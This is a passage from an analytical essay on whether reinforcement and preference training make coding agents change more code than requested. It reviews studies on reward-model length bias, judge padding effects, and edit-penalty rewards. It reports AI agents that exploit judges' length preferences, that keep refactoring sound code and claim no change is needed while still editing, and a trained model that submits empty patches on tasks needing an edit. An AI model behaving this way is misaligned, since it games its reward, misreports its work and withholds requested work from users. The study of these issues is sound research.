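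It's tempting to read this as a measure of over-editing, and Goel and colleagues cite the finding when they explain why over-editing matters. But METR didn't count unrequested changes. Reviewers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- The patch doesn't resolve the issue correctly, or it has bugs.
- It touches unrelated code and breaks it.
- Its code quality is poor, for example because it is verbose or doesn't follow the project's standards.

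The category for breaking unrelated code comes closest to covering unrequested changes, but it leaves out extra edits that do no damage. The code quality category includes verbose code and every other departure from the project's style. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

METR also removed some kinds of excess before or during the review, by deleting leftover debugging files from the patches and telling the maintainers to ignore the projects' requirements for tests. One result does hint at over-editing. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models, and it also had the largest average excess in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of small repairs. But this is one model on two quite different measures, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

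The METR study is better evidence about what the tests miss. Code can pass the tests and still have many faults that maintainers care about, and a reward for passing tests does nothing to correct those faults. This doesn't show that the reward caused the faults, or that extra edits made up a large share of them.

### Do the same faults occur in training tasks?

All of these audits looked at benchmarks, and a flawed benchmark can't change a model unless the model's developers also train on similar tasks. The public training sets SWE-rebench and SWE-Gym also take their tasks from pull requests, so their requests and tests can differ in the same way. The usual automatic filter won't remove a wide test, because the developer's patch includes the unmentioned behaviour and therefore passes.

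Careful reading can catch some of these tests, but it takes a lot of work. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 it kept still included at least 26 with wide tests. Reviewing the 21,336 tasks in SWE-rebench the same way would take about 64,000 reviews. Unless developers screen them another way, training sets of this kind probably contain wide tests at least as often as SWE-bench Verified does.

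Training tasks built by injecting bugs don't have this problem, at least in the same form. In SWE-smith, restoring the original code always earns the full reward, so no test can require a feature that the project didn't already have. The bug report might still leave out part of the damage, in which case the agent has to restore old behaviour that nobody mentioned.

If wide tests are an important cause of unrequested changes, a model trained on pull requests should make more of these changes than an otherwise identical model trained on injected bugs. No study discussed here makes that comparison. Zhu and colleagues trained on injected bugs with a known minimal fix, so any extra edits under their correctness reward must have another explanation. Their results don't show whether training on pull requests would have led to more extra edits.

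Private training sets may be cleaner than the public ones. OpenAI's second audit reports that models have made faulty tasks much easier to find, and a company can inspect its training data with the same tools. Searching for tasks that a model almost never solves will find many wide tests, including those it never passes and so learns nothing from. But the tasks that reinforce extra work are those where a broader patch sometimes passes and the requested fix alone doesn't, so the search needs to examine successes as well as failures.

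## Do human raters and reward models prefer longer and more thorough code?

When two patches both pass the tests, a human rater or reward model can still score one higher. If raters tend to favor patches that handle more cases or include longer explanations, preference training would reward extra edits even when the tests match the request perfectly. Unlike hedging against hidden tests, the extra code would be rewarded even if it never affected a test result. There is strong evidence that length influences such scores for chat answers, but the evidence for edits to existing code is much thinner and more mixed.

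### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of being chosen. If patches A and B have scores *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, then

chance that a rater chooses A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

If two patches get equal scores, the formula predicts that raters choose each one 50% of the time. If the patches are equally good but the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher, it predicts that raters choose the longer one 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%, of the time.

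Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters picked the longer of two equally good patches in 55 of 100 pairs, the best-fitting gap between the two patches' scores is ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2.

Nobody would notice such a slight preference in a single choice, but the reward model applies it to every patch it scores. Training an agent to raise that score also does nothing to keep its patches within the lengths the raters saw. If each further block of input checks added another 0.2, four blocks would add 0.8, and the formula would predict that raters choose the padded patch 69% of the time, even though the padding might thoroughly annoy real raters.

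A reward model can learn to favor longer patches even if no rater cares about length. Suppose the better patch in a pair is often longer because it handles a case that the shorter one missed. A reward model can easily detect length but has trouble determining whether a patch handles a case, so it can predict many of the raters' choices correctly by giving long patches higher scores. Patches that are long for worse reasons then score somewhat higher too.

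### Length bias in chat training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from StackExchange (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between assistant replies (RLCD). They sorted the outputs into narrow length bands and checked how much the reward rose within each band. The rest of the overall rise in reward came from the shift towards longer answers.

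They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers close to a fixed target length. The table's win rates show how often simulated raters preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Preference data | Mean length before and after training, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
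|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On general questions, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. On technical questions, which are closest to programming, more than half of the gain came from other sources. However, Singhal and colleagues point out that the original model's technical answers were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

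The win rates should be treated with some caution because the simulated raters were language models, which may themselves favour length. But length alone can't explain the win rates. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained on the length-only reward. Training for length apparently changed the content of the answers too.

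The people who run chat leaderboards later tried to remove this effect from their rankings. In 2024, AlpacaEval began adjusting its win rates for answer length, and Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment for length and formatting. These adjustments apply to comparisons of finished models and don't change the rewards used in training.

Correcting the reward model itself is harder, because length sometimes reflects quality. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training pairs by length, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in later corrections, two of which reduced the correlation with length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

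Recent reward models still give higher scores to longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between score and length, including in models trained to have no length bias. In one case the study's own correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. A positive correlation doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may be better on average. A cleaner test is to add text that contributes nothing and see whether the score rises.

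*Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with five language models as judges. On a scale where zero means no preference for the padded answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. These are older models, but the spread suggests that language models used as judges don't inevitably prefer padding. All five usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, with accuracy between 88% and 100%.

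That last result complicates the comparison with code. A judge can penalise filler and still reward completeness. An unrequested input check changes how the code behaves, so it isn't filler, and the judge has to decide whether the user wanted it.

### What reward models and judges do with code

An analysis of errors in *CodeScaler* provides the most direct evidence of length bias in a code reward model. The model scored groups of solutions to programming contest problems, and the researchers compared its rankings with the test results. When the solution it scored highest in a group was wrong, the code was on average 28% longer than when that solution was right, and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. The response it scored lowest was half as long when the solution was correct as when it was wrong.

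In one example, the problem was to count the swaps needed to sort black and white balls. The reward model gave a short, correct solution a score of 3.9 and a wrong one with explanatory comments 7.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that 3.6-point gap implies a 97% chance that the wrong solution would be preferred.

The preference pairs used to train this reward model came from tests, so human taste can't be the whole explanation. In each pair, the preferred solution passed every test and the rejected solution failed at least one. But the researchers started from a general-purpose reward model, which may already have scored longer responses higher, and longer solutions may also have passed more often in the training data.

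The averages also compare solutions to different tasks. Hard problems tend to produce both longer code and more scoring mistakes, which could create some of the difference without any bias. Contest solutions also start from an empty file, so there is no existing code for a model to change unasked.

*SWE-RM* (2025) presents a reward model for software engineering agents working on repository tasks, and argues that such a model is useful because tests can't distinguish between two successful attempts. Using it in reinforcement learning raised the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points over training with tests alone. That gain is a good reason for developers to adopt such rewards, but it doesn't show whether the model's scores favoured larger or smaller patches.

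Other experiments change how code looks without changing its behaviour. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) replaced variable names with random strings and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether the code was correct. When the random names had two or more characters, the model judged both correct and incorrect programs more favourably than the same programs with their original names, and longer names had a larger effect. Random names make code harder to read, so the model seems to have treated length as a sign of sophistication.

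In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code the same and changed what accompanied it. Their judges compared a good and a bad candidate, and in the test for verbosity bias, one candidate came with a long note justifying it. They list verbosity among the cues that caused large, systematic shifts in the judgments of two small open models. The note helped when it favoured the good candidate and hurt when it favoured the bad one. When a note drew attention to qualities irrelevant to correctness, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at judging tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

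This experiment may apply more to an agent's final message than to its patch. An agent rewarded by such a judge could raise its score by writing a longer justification of the same one-line fix. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work that is closer to over-editing, in which redundant code misled judges without changing the program's behaviour.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of research on the quality of generated code, concludes that length bias in preference training "plausibly" contributes to verbose code. But it notes that the studies behind this idea did not examine code quality directly.

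### What developers choose when they compare edits

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, asked 13 judges, including two reward models, to predict about 500 choices that developers had made between code edits. For each choice, a developer had highlighted some code, written an instruction and picked between edits from two models. The researchers ran the same test on code completions and on chat answers about code.

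The judges were poor at predicting which edit the developer would choose. Excluding cases where a judge changed its answer when the order of the two edits was swapped, the best judge was right 56% of the time. The two reward models scored 47% and 46%, slightly worse than chance. These choices are hard for people to predict too. A panel of human annotators agreed with the developer on only about two thirds of a small sample of 30.

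To find out what drove the choices, Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare the edits in each pair on ten criteria, such as brevity and thoroughness of error handling. They then fitted separate statistical models to the developers' choices and to each judge's choices, and compared the weight of each criterion across the models.

For edits, no judge differed significantly from developers on brevity or error handling. This is evidence against judges favoring much more defensive code than developers do, although the judges had instructions to ignore length, which a reward model used in training does not have. The comparison also measures only the difference between judges and developers. If both favored extra error handling equally, the difference would be zero, but training on either set of preferences could still reward extra error handling.

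One reward model, GRM-Gemma-2B, did put significantly more weight than developers on careful handling of data types. The paper's example of this criterion converts a value to an integer and raises an error if it is negative, which is the kind of check that agents add without being asked. But 13 judges and ten criteria make 130 comparisons for edits, of which six were significant. At a 95% confidence level, chance alone would produce about that many, so this result is weak evidence.

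The results are clearer for chat answers, where four judges, including GPT-5, put significantly more weight than developers on detailed explanation of the code. The study concludes that judges prefer longer explanations while people prefer shorter ones. Of those four, only Skywork Critic also put significantly more weight than developers on clear, well-documented code when it judged edits. An agent trained on chat preferences might learn to explain too much and still write compact patches, so a bias toward longer explanations in chat doesn't establish a bias toward longer code.

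On average, developers in the study gave more weight than judges did to explicit, well-documented code, so they didn't simply want the smallest edit either. Mittal and colleagues suggest that developers treat an edit as a chance to improve readability. A reward model trained on the developers' choices might encourage extra comments and clearer names, though not necessarily extra input checks.

Other evidence suggests that people prefer shorter code and smaller changes. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes that people prefer simple, concise code, and the three developers recruited by Zhu and colleagues overwhelmingly found smaller repairs easier to review. But those developers were asked specifically how easy the repairs were to review and how faithful they were to the original. A rater who chooses between two finished functions may be more impressed by an added check,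 and may never look at how many lines changed. Whether human preferences favor larger or smaller patches could therefore depend on what raters see and what they are asked. Users of a live product, who have to keep the edit, may judge differently from both groups.

### Rubrics that award points for completeness

Some graders replace a single overall judgement with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. Padding earns nothing under a specific rubric, but extra behaviour can earn a lot. Consider an invented rubric for the `parse_date` bug, with one point for each of four criteria:

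- The patch fixes the reported error.
- Existing behaviour still works.
- The function handles other invalid inputs.
- Comments explain the change.

The fix alone scores 2 of 4 points (0.5), while a patch that also adds a type check and a comment scores all 4 (1.0). The rubric rewards the extra edits even if the judge is perfectly accurate and has no bias towards length, because the third and fourth criteria give points for work the user didn't request.

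A criterion for staying within the request can offset this. If the rubric also gave two points for changing only what the report required, both patches would earn 4 of 6. The fix alone would score higher only if the new criterion were worth more than two points.

Some of the criteria that Mittal and colleagues extracted favour adding code, and others favour restraint. For edits, "Robustness and Error Handling" favours comprehensive error management, while for chat answers, "Focus and Conciseness" favours making only the requested change. They used these criteria to explain choices, not to train a model, and none of the studies discussed here trained a coding agent on a rubric and measured its patches. Rubric rewards are therefore a plausible cause of unrequested changes, but there is no direct evidence yet, and a rubric's effect depends on which criteria its writers include.

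### A small preference can dominate when every attempt passes

Developers often combine tests with a learned score, and bias in that score may still matter even when its weight is small. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping test results as the anchor in such combinations. It also describes Posterior-GRPO, a method that gives the preference reward only when the code runs successfully. This stops a persuasive but broken patch from winning, but the preference reward can still favor one working patch over another.

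Suppose a failing patch gets a reward of 0, a compact passing patch gets 1.00, and a longer passing patch gets 1.02 because the judge slightly prefers it. Group-relative training turns these rewards into very different advantages in the two groups of four below.

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of compact passing patches | Advantage of longer passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
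| Two attempts fail | 0, 0, 1.00, 1.02 | 0.505 | 0.505 | +0.98 | +1.02 |
| All attempts pass | 1.00, 1.00, 1.02, 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.01 | −1 | +1 |

In the group with failures, the judge's preference has little effect, and training reinforces both kinds of passing patch almost equally. When every attempt passes, the rewards differ only because of the judge. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns a difference of 0.02 into a gap of 2, about 50 times the gap between passing patches in the group with failures. Training then discourages the compact patches as strongly as it would normally discourage failures.

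A real judge's scores would also vary for reasons unrelated to length. If that variation had a standard deviation of 0.05, the average gap in the all-passing group would shrink to about 0.39, still roughly ten times the gap in the mixed group. Over many groups, this random variation would tend to cancel out, leaving the effect of a consistent preference for longer patches.

Groups in which every attempt passes also become more common as an agent improves. With eight independent attempts at a task, the chance that all of them pass is 0.4% at a pass rate of 50% but 43% at a pass rate of 90%. These groups provide no training signal without a judge, so when one is added, their signal comes entirely from the judge's preferences.

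Without the division by the standard deviation, the gap between longer and compact passing patches is 0.02 in both groups, so the judge's influence stays small. Developers can also reduce the danger by leaving out groups whose attempts all pass. The mechanism amplifies any preference in the judge's scores, so a judge that scored compact patches slightly higher would make patches smaller just as effectively.

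### Agents that keep refactoring when asked

Preference training might also cause excess edits by teaching a model to please the user, even if raters don't prefer larger patches. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents respond when a user keeps asking for improvements to sound code. They used 60 small Java projects, of which 50 were reference solutions to standard algorithm problems and ten were highly graded student assignments. A simulated developer asked Codex or Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor each project (improve its structure without changing its behaviour), but never said what to change or why.

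Across five models, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns (15%). Most of the improvement in standard quality measures came in the first turn. After that, the agents mostly added code, and the classes became more dependent on one another. On the algorithm problems, the amount of code an agent changed before first declining to edit averaged from 8 times the original program's size for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31 times for GPT-5.4. On the larger student projects, the average was less than the original's size.

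Agents that stopped making changes could start again when asked. On the algorithm problems, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined after about three turns, earlier than any other model, but later requests led it to change another 6.7 times the original amount of code.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code in the same turn in which they said no change was needed. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 made edits in up to 72% of the turns containing such a statement. This figure is less reliable because the study found the statements with a keyword search, and some of the apparent contradictions may be errors in that search. Of the turns the search flagged, 28% contained edits. The study counts these turns as false alarms when it reports the search's precision, but as contradictions when it reports the agents' behaviour.

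The researchers call the behaviour over-compliance and connect it to sycophancy, which earlier work on language models attributes to training on human approval. Their experiment doesn't test that connection, because all five models were finished products and the study didn't vary the reward or compare versions from before and after preference training. The behaviour persisted with more reasoning effort and with requests written in the style of an experienced developer, but neither result identifies the stage of training responsible.

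The agents were also asked to make these edits. A user who asks for refactoring ten times suggests that more changes are welcome, and an agent that follows instructions literally would comply even without preference training. Training only on tasks that need a change could produce the same result. The study is better evidence that agents are bad at refusing pointless work than that they add work nobody requested, such as writing 60 new lines when asked to fix one.

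## What happens to edit size when the reward is changed?

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models, but four research groups have trained small open models and measured how the training affected edit size. Three used an edit-aware reward, which gives points for correct code and subtracts points for unnecessary changes. The fourth made edits smaller by fine-tuning without a reward.

Penalising large edits reliably makes edits smaller, but showing that the correctness reward had made them larger also requires measuring the model before that training. Only one of the four studies compares three versions of a model on the same tests: untrained, trained for correctness alone, and trained with a reward that also accounts for edit size. It found that training for correctness alone increased over-editing.

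### A reward that subtracts for excess edits

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,141 programs from DeepCoder, a public set of programming problems. They planted between one and ten small errors in each program, so they knew the minimal fix, and had the model attempt each repair 16 times. A failed repair earned −0.2, and a passing one earned

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

A passing repair with no excess therefore earns 0.1. With an excess of 0.2 it earns −0.1, still more than a failed repair. With an excess of 0.3 it earns −0.2, the same as a failed repair, and a larger excess earns even less. In an invented group of four, subtracting the mean reward gives these advantages.

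| Attempt | Excess edit distance | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Fix with some extra code | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Fix with a lot of extra code | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Failed repair | Not counted | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Training discourages the bulkiest working repair as strongly as the failure. But if the repair with an excess of 0.2 were the only success in its group, its advantage would be +0.075, and training would reinforce it. If the only success had an excess of 0.4, its advantage would be −0.075 and each of the three failures would get +0.025, so training would discourage the only working repair. A penalty this harsh could plausibly have reduced correctness.

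The table below compares four versions of the reward on 400 programs containing types of error that the model hadn't seen in training. Added complexity measures how much branching and nesting a repair introduces.

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Correctness, edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
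| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Adding the edit penalty to the correctness reward cut the excess by almost three quarters. Chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a reduction this large. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the edit-aware training with 8 and then 4 attempts per program, the excess was 0.030 and 0.046.

The pass rate was also higher with the penalty, by about 19 programs out of 400. The difference could plausibly be due to chance, but there is also a good reason to expect one. When all 16 attempts pass, a correctness reward no longer distinguishes between them but an edit-aware reward does, so the model gets more practice at finding exactly where the error is.

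Penalising something in the reward doesn't always reduce it, though. The version that also penalised complexity led to more added complexity than the correctness reward did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the complexity score is too coarse for such small repairs.

### Learning from examples of small fixes

They also tried three ways of teaching small edits without reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the minimal fixes. In rejection-sampled fine-tuning, the model wrote eight repairs per program and was then trained to imitate the three smallest that passed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, trained it to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.

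| Training method | Pass rate, familiar errors | Excess, familiar errors | Pass rate, new errors | Excess, new errors | Change on a general coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with the edit-aware reward | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

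Supervised fine-tuning appears to work very well on familiar errors, but the model seems to have learned to reverse those particular errors rather than to edit carefully. On new errors, it fixed fewer than half the programs. Its excess editing there was tiny, but this was measured only on successful repairs, so we can't infer much from it about how the model would treat code it can't easily fix.

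Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of small edits and general skill. The preference for small edits also carried over from artificial Python errors to real bugs in human-written Java, so it is fairly general. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects, the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.105 to 0.074 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Neither model's pass rate fell by more than half a point, but the rates were already low, at about 7% and 15%. Training only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, achieved nearly the same reduction.

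### Had the correctness reward made the edits larger?

Answering this would require comparing 0.189 and 0.050 with the untrained model's excess on these programs, which the tables in Zhu and colleagues' study don't include.

The paper does report the untrained model's excess on a different test, in which every program came from BigCodeBench and had exactly one error. On that test, training with the edit penalty lowered excess from the untrained model's 0.089 to 0.024, and the pass rate went from 74.5% to 75.3%. But 0.089 can't serve as the missing baseline for the main test, because excess depends heavily on the test and there is no simple way to convert between the two. The corresponding reinforcement learning run had about half as much excess on the one-error test as on the main one, while the DPO run had a seventh as much.

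The adapter runs are more informative because they used the main test and the edit-aware reward. The adapter's size, called its rank, limits how much training can change the model.

| Adapter rank | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 0.166 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 0.112 |
| 16 | 80.5% | 0.087 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 0.065 |
| 64 | 79.7% | 0.051 |

The excess fell as training had more room to change the model. If even the rank-1 adapter, at 0.166, reduced the excess somewhat, the untrained model's excess must have been higher than that. The correctness-only model, at 0.189, would then be at most about 0.02 above its starting point, and might even be below it. This inference rests on single training runs, but it suggests that most of the excess was there before training and that the correctness reward mainly failed to remove it.

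### An experiment with all three measurements

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did measure the untrained model, and got a different result. They used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. To make training data, they had a model plant errors in correct programs and kept a varied selection of about 10,000 broken programs for Python and 11,000 for Verilog. They then trained one copy of each model for correctness alone and another with an edit-aware reward, keeping the data, number of steps and other settings the same.

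The paper's main measure counts a repair only if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the known fix does. Such repairs appear in the table as "correct and compact". The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of passing repairs that changed more lines than the known fix.

| Test | Training | Pass rate | Correct and compact | Passing repairs larger than the known fix |
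|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 3B | None | 53.8% | 33.7% | 37% |
| Python, 3B | Correctness only | 80.5% | 34.3% | 57% |
| Python, 3B | Edit-aware | 79.1% | 68.0% | 14% |
| Python, 7B | None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 30% |
| Python, 7B | Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 47% |
| Python, 7B | Edit-aware | 91.2% | 81.6% | 10% |
| Verilog, 3B | None | 45.9% | 34.1% | 26% |
| Verilog, 3B | Correctness only | 47.9% | 18.6% | 61% |
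| Verilog, 3B | Edit-aware | 52.6% | 37.4% | 29% |
| Verilog, 7B | None | 57.4% | 36.7% | 36% |
| Verilog, 7B | Correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% | 88% |
| Verilog, 7B | Edit-aware | 68.7% | 68.1% | 1% |

Training that rewarded only correctness raised the share of oversized repairs in all four comparisons. Ke and colleagues also tracked edit size during training, and it grew as correctness improved. The edit distance, counted in lines, eventually exceeded 60% of the broken program's length.

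The edits may have grown because training allowed the models to solve harder problems that needed more rewriting. This could explain the result for the smaller model on Python, where the pass rate rose by 27 points and the rate of correct and compact repairs barely changed. It can't explain the other three results, where that rate fell even though the pass rate rose. On Python, the larger model's rate of correct and compact repairs fell from 60.7% to 47.4%, so at least 13% of its attempts must have gone from compact successes to larger repairs or failures. The drop on Verilog was 28 points.

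Comparing only the two trained models would overstate the effect of the correctness reward. For the larger model on Python, 47% of passing repairs were oversized after correctness-only training and 10% after edit-aware training, a gap of about 37 points. About 17 of those points come from growth under the correctness reward, so attributing the whole gap to that reward would double its apparent effect. The other 19 or so come from the penalty in edit-aware training, which reduced the share of oversized repairs below its level before training.

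Ke and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and they took the Verilog training and test programs from the same collection, which may have made the tests unusually easy for the trained models. But the shift is large and goes in the same direction in both languages and at both sizes. It is the strongest evidence discussed here that rewarding correct code can increase over-editing, rather than just fail to discourage it.

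### Why rewriting can pay

The models in this experiment received a description of the problem and the broken code, and they had to return a complete program. A model that couldn't find the error could ignore the code and solve the problem from the description, which would produce a large edit but still earn the full reward. Ke and colleagues interpret their results this way, saying that the model makes large modifications to "hit" a correct solution instead of finding the fault.

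The earlier derivation predicts that edits grow when reward and edit size have a positive covariance, which would happen if rewrites passed more often than attempts at a precise fix. Ke and colleagues don't report the sizes of passing and failing attempts separately, so their results can't confirm this directly. The length bias in GRPO is a poor alternative explanation because it favours shorter successful attempts, and the settings they list average over tokens in a way that should remove it.

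This is a different mechanism from hedging against hidden tests. In one of their examples, a function that rounds a number supplied as text mishandles numbers ending in .5. The edit-aware model corrected two lines. The correctness-only model replaced the whole function with one about half as long, which no longer handled empty text and still rounded some negative numbers incorrectly. So the over-editing that grew in training can include deleting defensive code, while the most common habit Zhu and colleagues found in frontier models was adding it.

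The edit-aware models solved about as many problems as the correctness-only ones, or more, so rewriting also wasn't necessary for a high pass rate. The correctness-only models probably learned to rewrite because rewriting is easier to discover. Early in training, a model that is bad at locating errors sometimes succeeds by starting over, and training reinforces that approach before the model learns to make precise fixes. Penalizing large edits gives the model an incentive to learn precise fixes.

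A model that has learned to rewrite code may keep doing so where it makes the results worse. Ke and colleagues took a model trained for correctness on Python and tested it on Verilog. Its pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its rate of correct and compact repairs fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. This is the pattern expected if the reward created a habit of rewriting in Python that the model then carried over to Verilog. The model was evidently not choosing rewrites because they improved its chances on the Verilog tests.

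### What a penalty can cost

An edit penalty can be much gentler than subtracting the full excess. Ke and colleagues apply theirs only when most attempts in a group pass, and they compare each correct repair with the other correct repairs in the group. Writing *z* for how many standard deviations a repair's edit size is above the average for those repairs, the reward for a passing repair is

reward = 1 − β ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

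where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, a repair of average size earns 0.975, one that is a standard deviation larger earns 0.963, and one that is a standard deviation smaller earns 0.987. A passing repair can never earn less than 0.95, so a bulky fix always beats a failure, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' scheme. The method also doesn't need to know the minimal fix, which makes it easier to use on real bugs.

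When every attempt in a group passes, training amplifies even a 0.02 difference in reward, just as it would amplify a judge's slight preference for longer patches.

Making the penalty stronger reduced correctness. On Python, the larger model's pass rate was 91.2% with β at 0.05 and 88.8% with β at 0.25. It fell to 85.1% with β at 0.2 and the penalty applied whenever at least half of the attempts passed.

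Edit-aware training has a less obvious drawback when the smaller model gets several tries. With ten attempts at each Python problem, the edit-aware version solves 81.1% of the problems at least once, compared with 88.4% for the correctness-only version and 86.5% for the untrained model. Edit-aware training made the model's first attempt far better than the untrained model's, but apparently made its attempts more alike. Someone generating many repairs and keeping whichever one worked would do slightly better without this training.

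### When leaving the code alone scores too well

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by a penalty instead of subtracting one. The researchers first tested whether models change more of the code when another model wrote it. They had five models write their own versions of functions from Rust projects, then asked each model to make the same change to every version. The four open-weight models made larger edits to other models' code than to their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. Some over-editing may therefore come from models rewriting unfamiliar code in their own style.

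They then trained Olmo3 7B, which made the largest edits of the five, on 355 tasks where another model had written the code. The reward multiplies two scores. One is for test success, with 0.2 points for code that builds, up to 0.4 for keeping existing behaviour and up to 0.4 for adding the new behaviour. The other measures similarity to the code before the edit:

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × *D*model ÷ *D*developer)

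Each *D* is roughly the number of characters changed multiplied by the number of lines changed, so an edit that changes twice as many characters and twice as many lines as the developer's has a *D* about four times as large.

| Result | Test score | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit, same size as the developer's | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct edit, twice the characters and twice the lines | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
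| No edit, but the code still builds and keeps its existing behaviour | 0.6 | About 1 | About 0.60 |

A model can thus earn a higher reward by doing nothing than by making a correct edit that changes more than about 1.4 times as many characters and lines as the developer's. This reward can encourage empty patches, which ordinary training tasks discourage.

The trained model left the code unchanged in about 20% of tasks, even though every task required an edit. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as caution when the model doesn't know how to make the change. They also found that the model sometimes ignored small but necessary requests, especially when it had to rename an identifier throughout the code.

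The results below compare Olmo3 7B before and after training. On each task, edit size runs from 0 for the smallest edit made by any of the compared models to 1 for the largest.

| Who wrote the code | Edit size, all tasks | Edit size, tasks solved both before and after | Share of edits passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.22 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 16.2% → 18.4% |
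| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 20.0% → 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.25 | 12.4% → 20.9% |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 0.47 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.02 | 24.1% → 20.3% |

Across all tasks, edits shrank by more than half, but that figure includes failed edits and tasks where the model did nothing. Among tasks that the model solved both before and after training, edits to other models' code shrank by 26 to 42%, which is a fairer estimate of how much unnecessary editing the training removed. The last row's improvement is based on ten or fewer such tasks, so it is weak evidence.

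Correctness improved on code from the four other models. The apparent loss on Olmo3's own code is three tasks out of 79, from 19 solved to 16. But the main comparisons are with the untrained model and with prompting for minimal edits, not with a model trained on test success alone. They can't show how much of the gain in correctness came from the penalty rather than the extra practice with tests, or whether training on the test score alone would have made the edits larger.

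In the cases Zhong and colleagues inspected by hand, the original model sometimes failed because it added too much. When asked to support another type of processor, it invented a new type definition with invalid syntax, and the program no longer compiled. The trained model added only the required case. Training on test success could discourage additions that break the program, even without a penalty for larger edits, because code that fails the tests gets no reward.

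### Smaller edits without changing a reward

In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reduced edit size without using rewards. They fine-tuned three small coding models on 1,535 pairs of broken and corrected programs. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the correct answer equal weight, whether the model should copy it from the broken program or change it. PAFT matches the two versions and gives more weight to the tokens that stay the same, which trains the model more strongly to copy them. It also trains on both the prompt and the answer, and shows the model small repairs before large ones.

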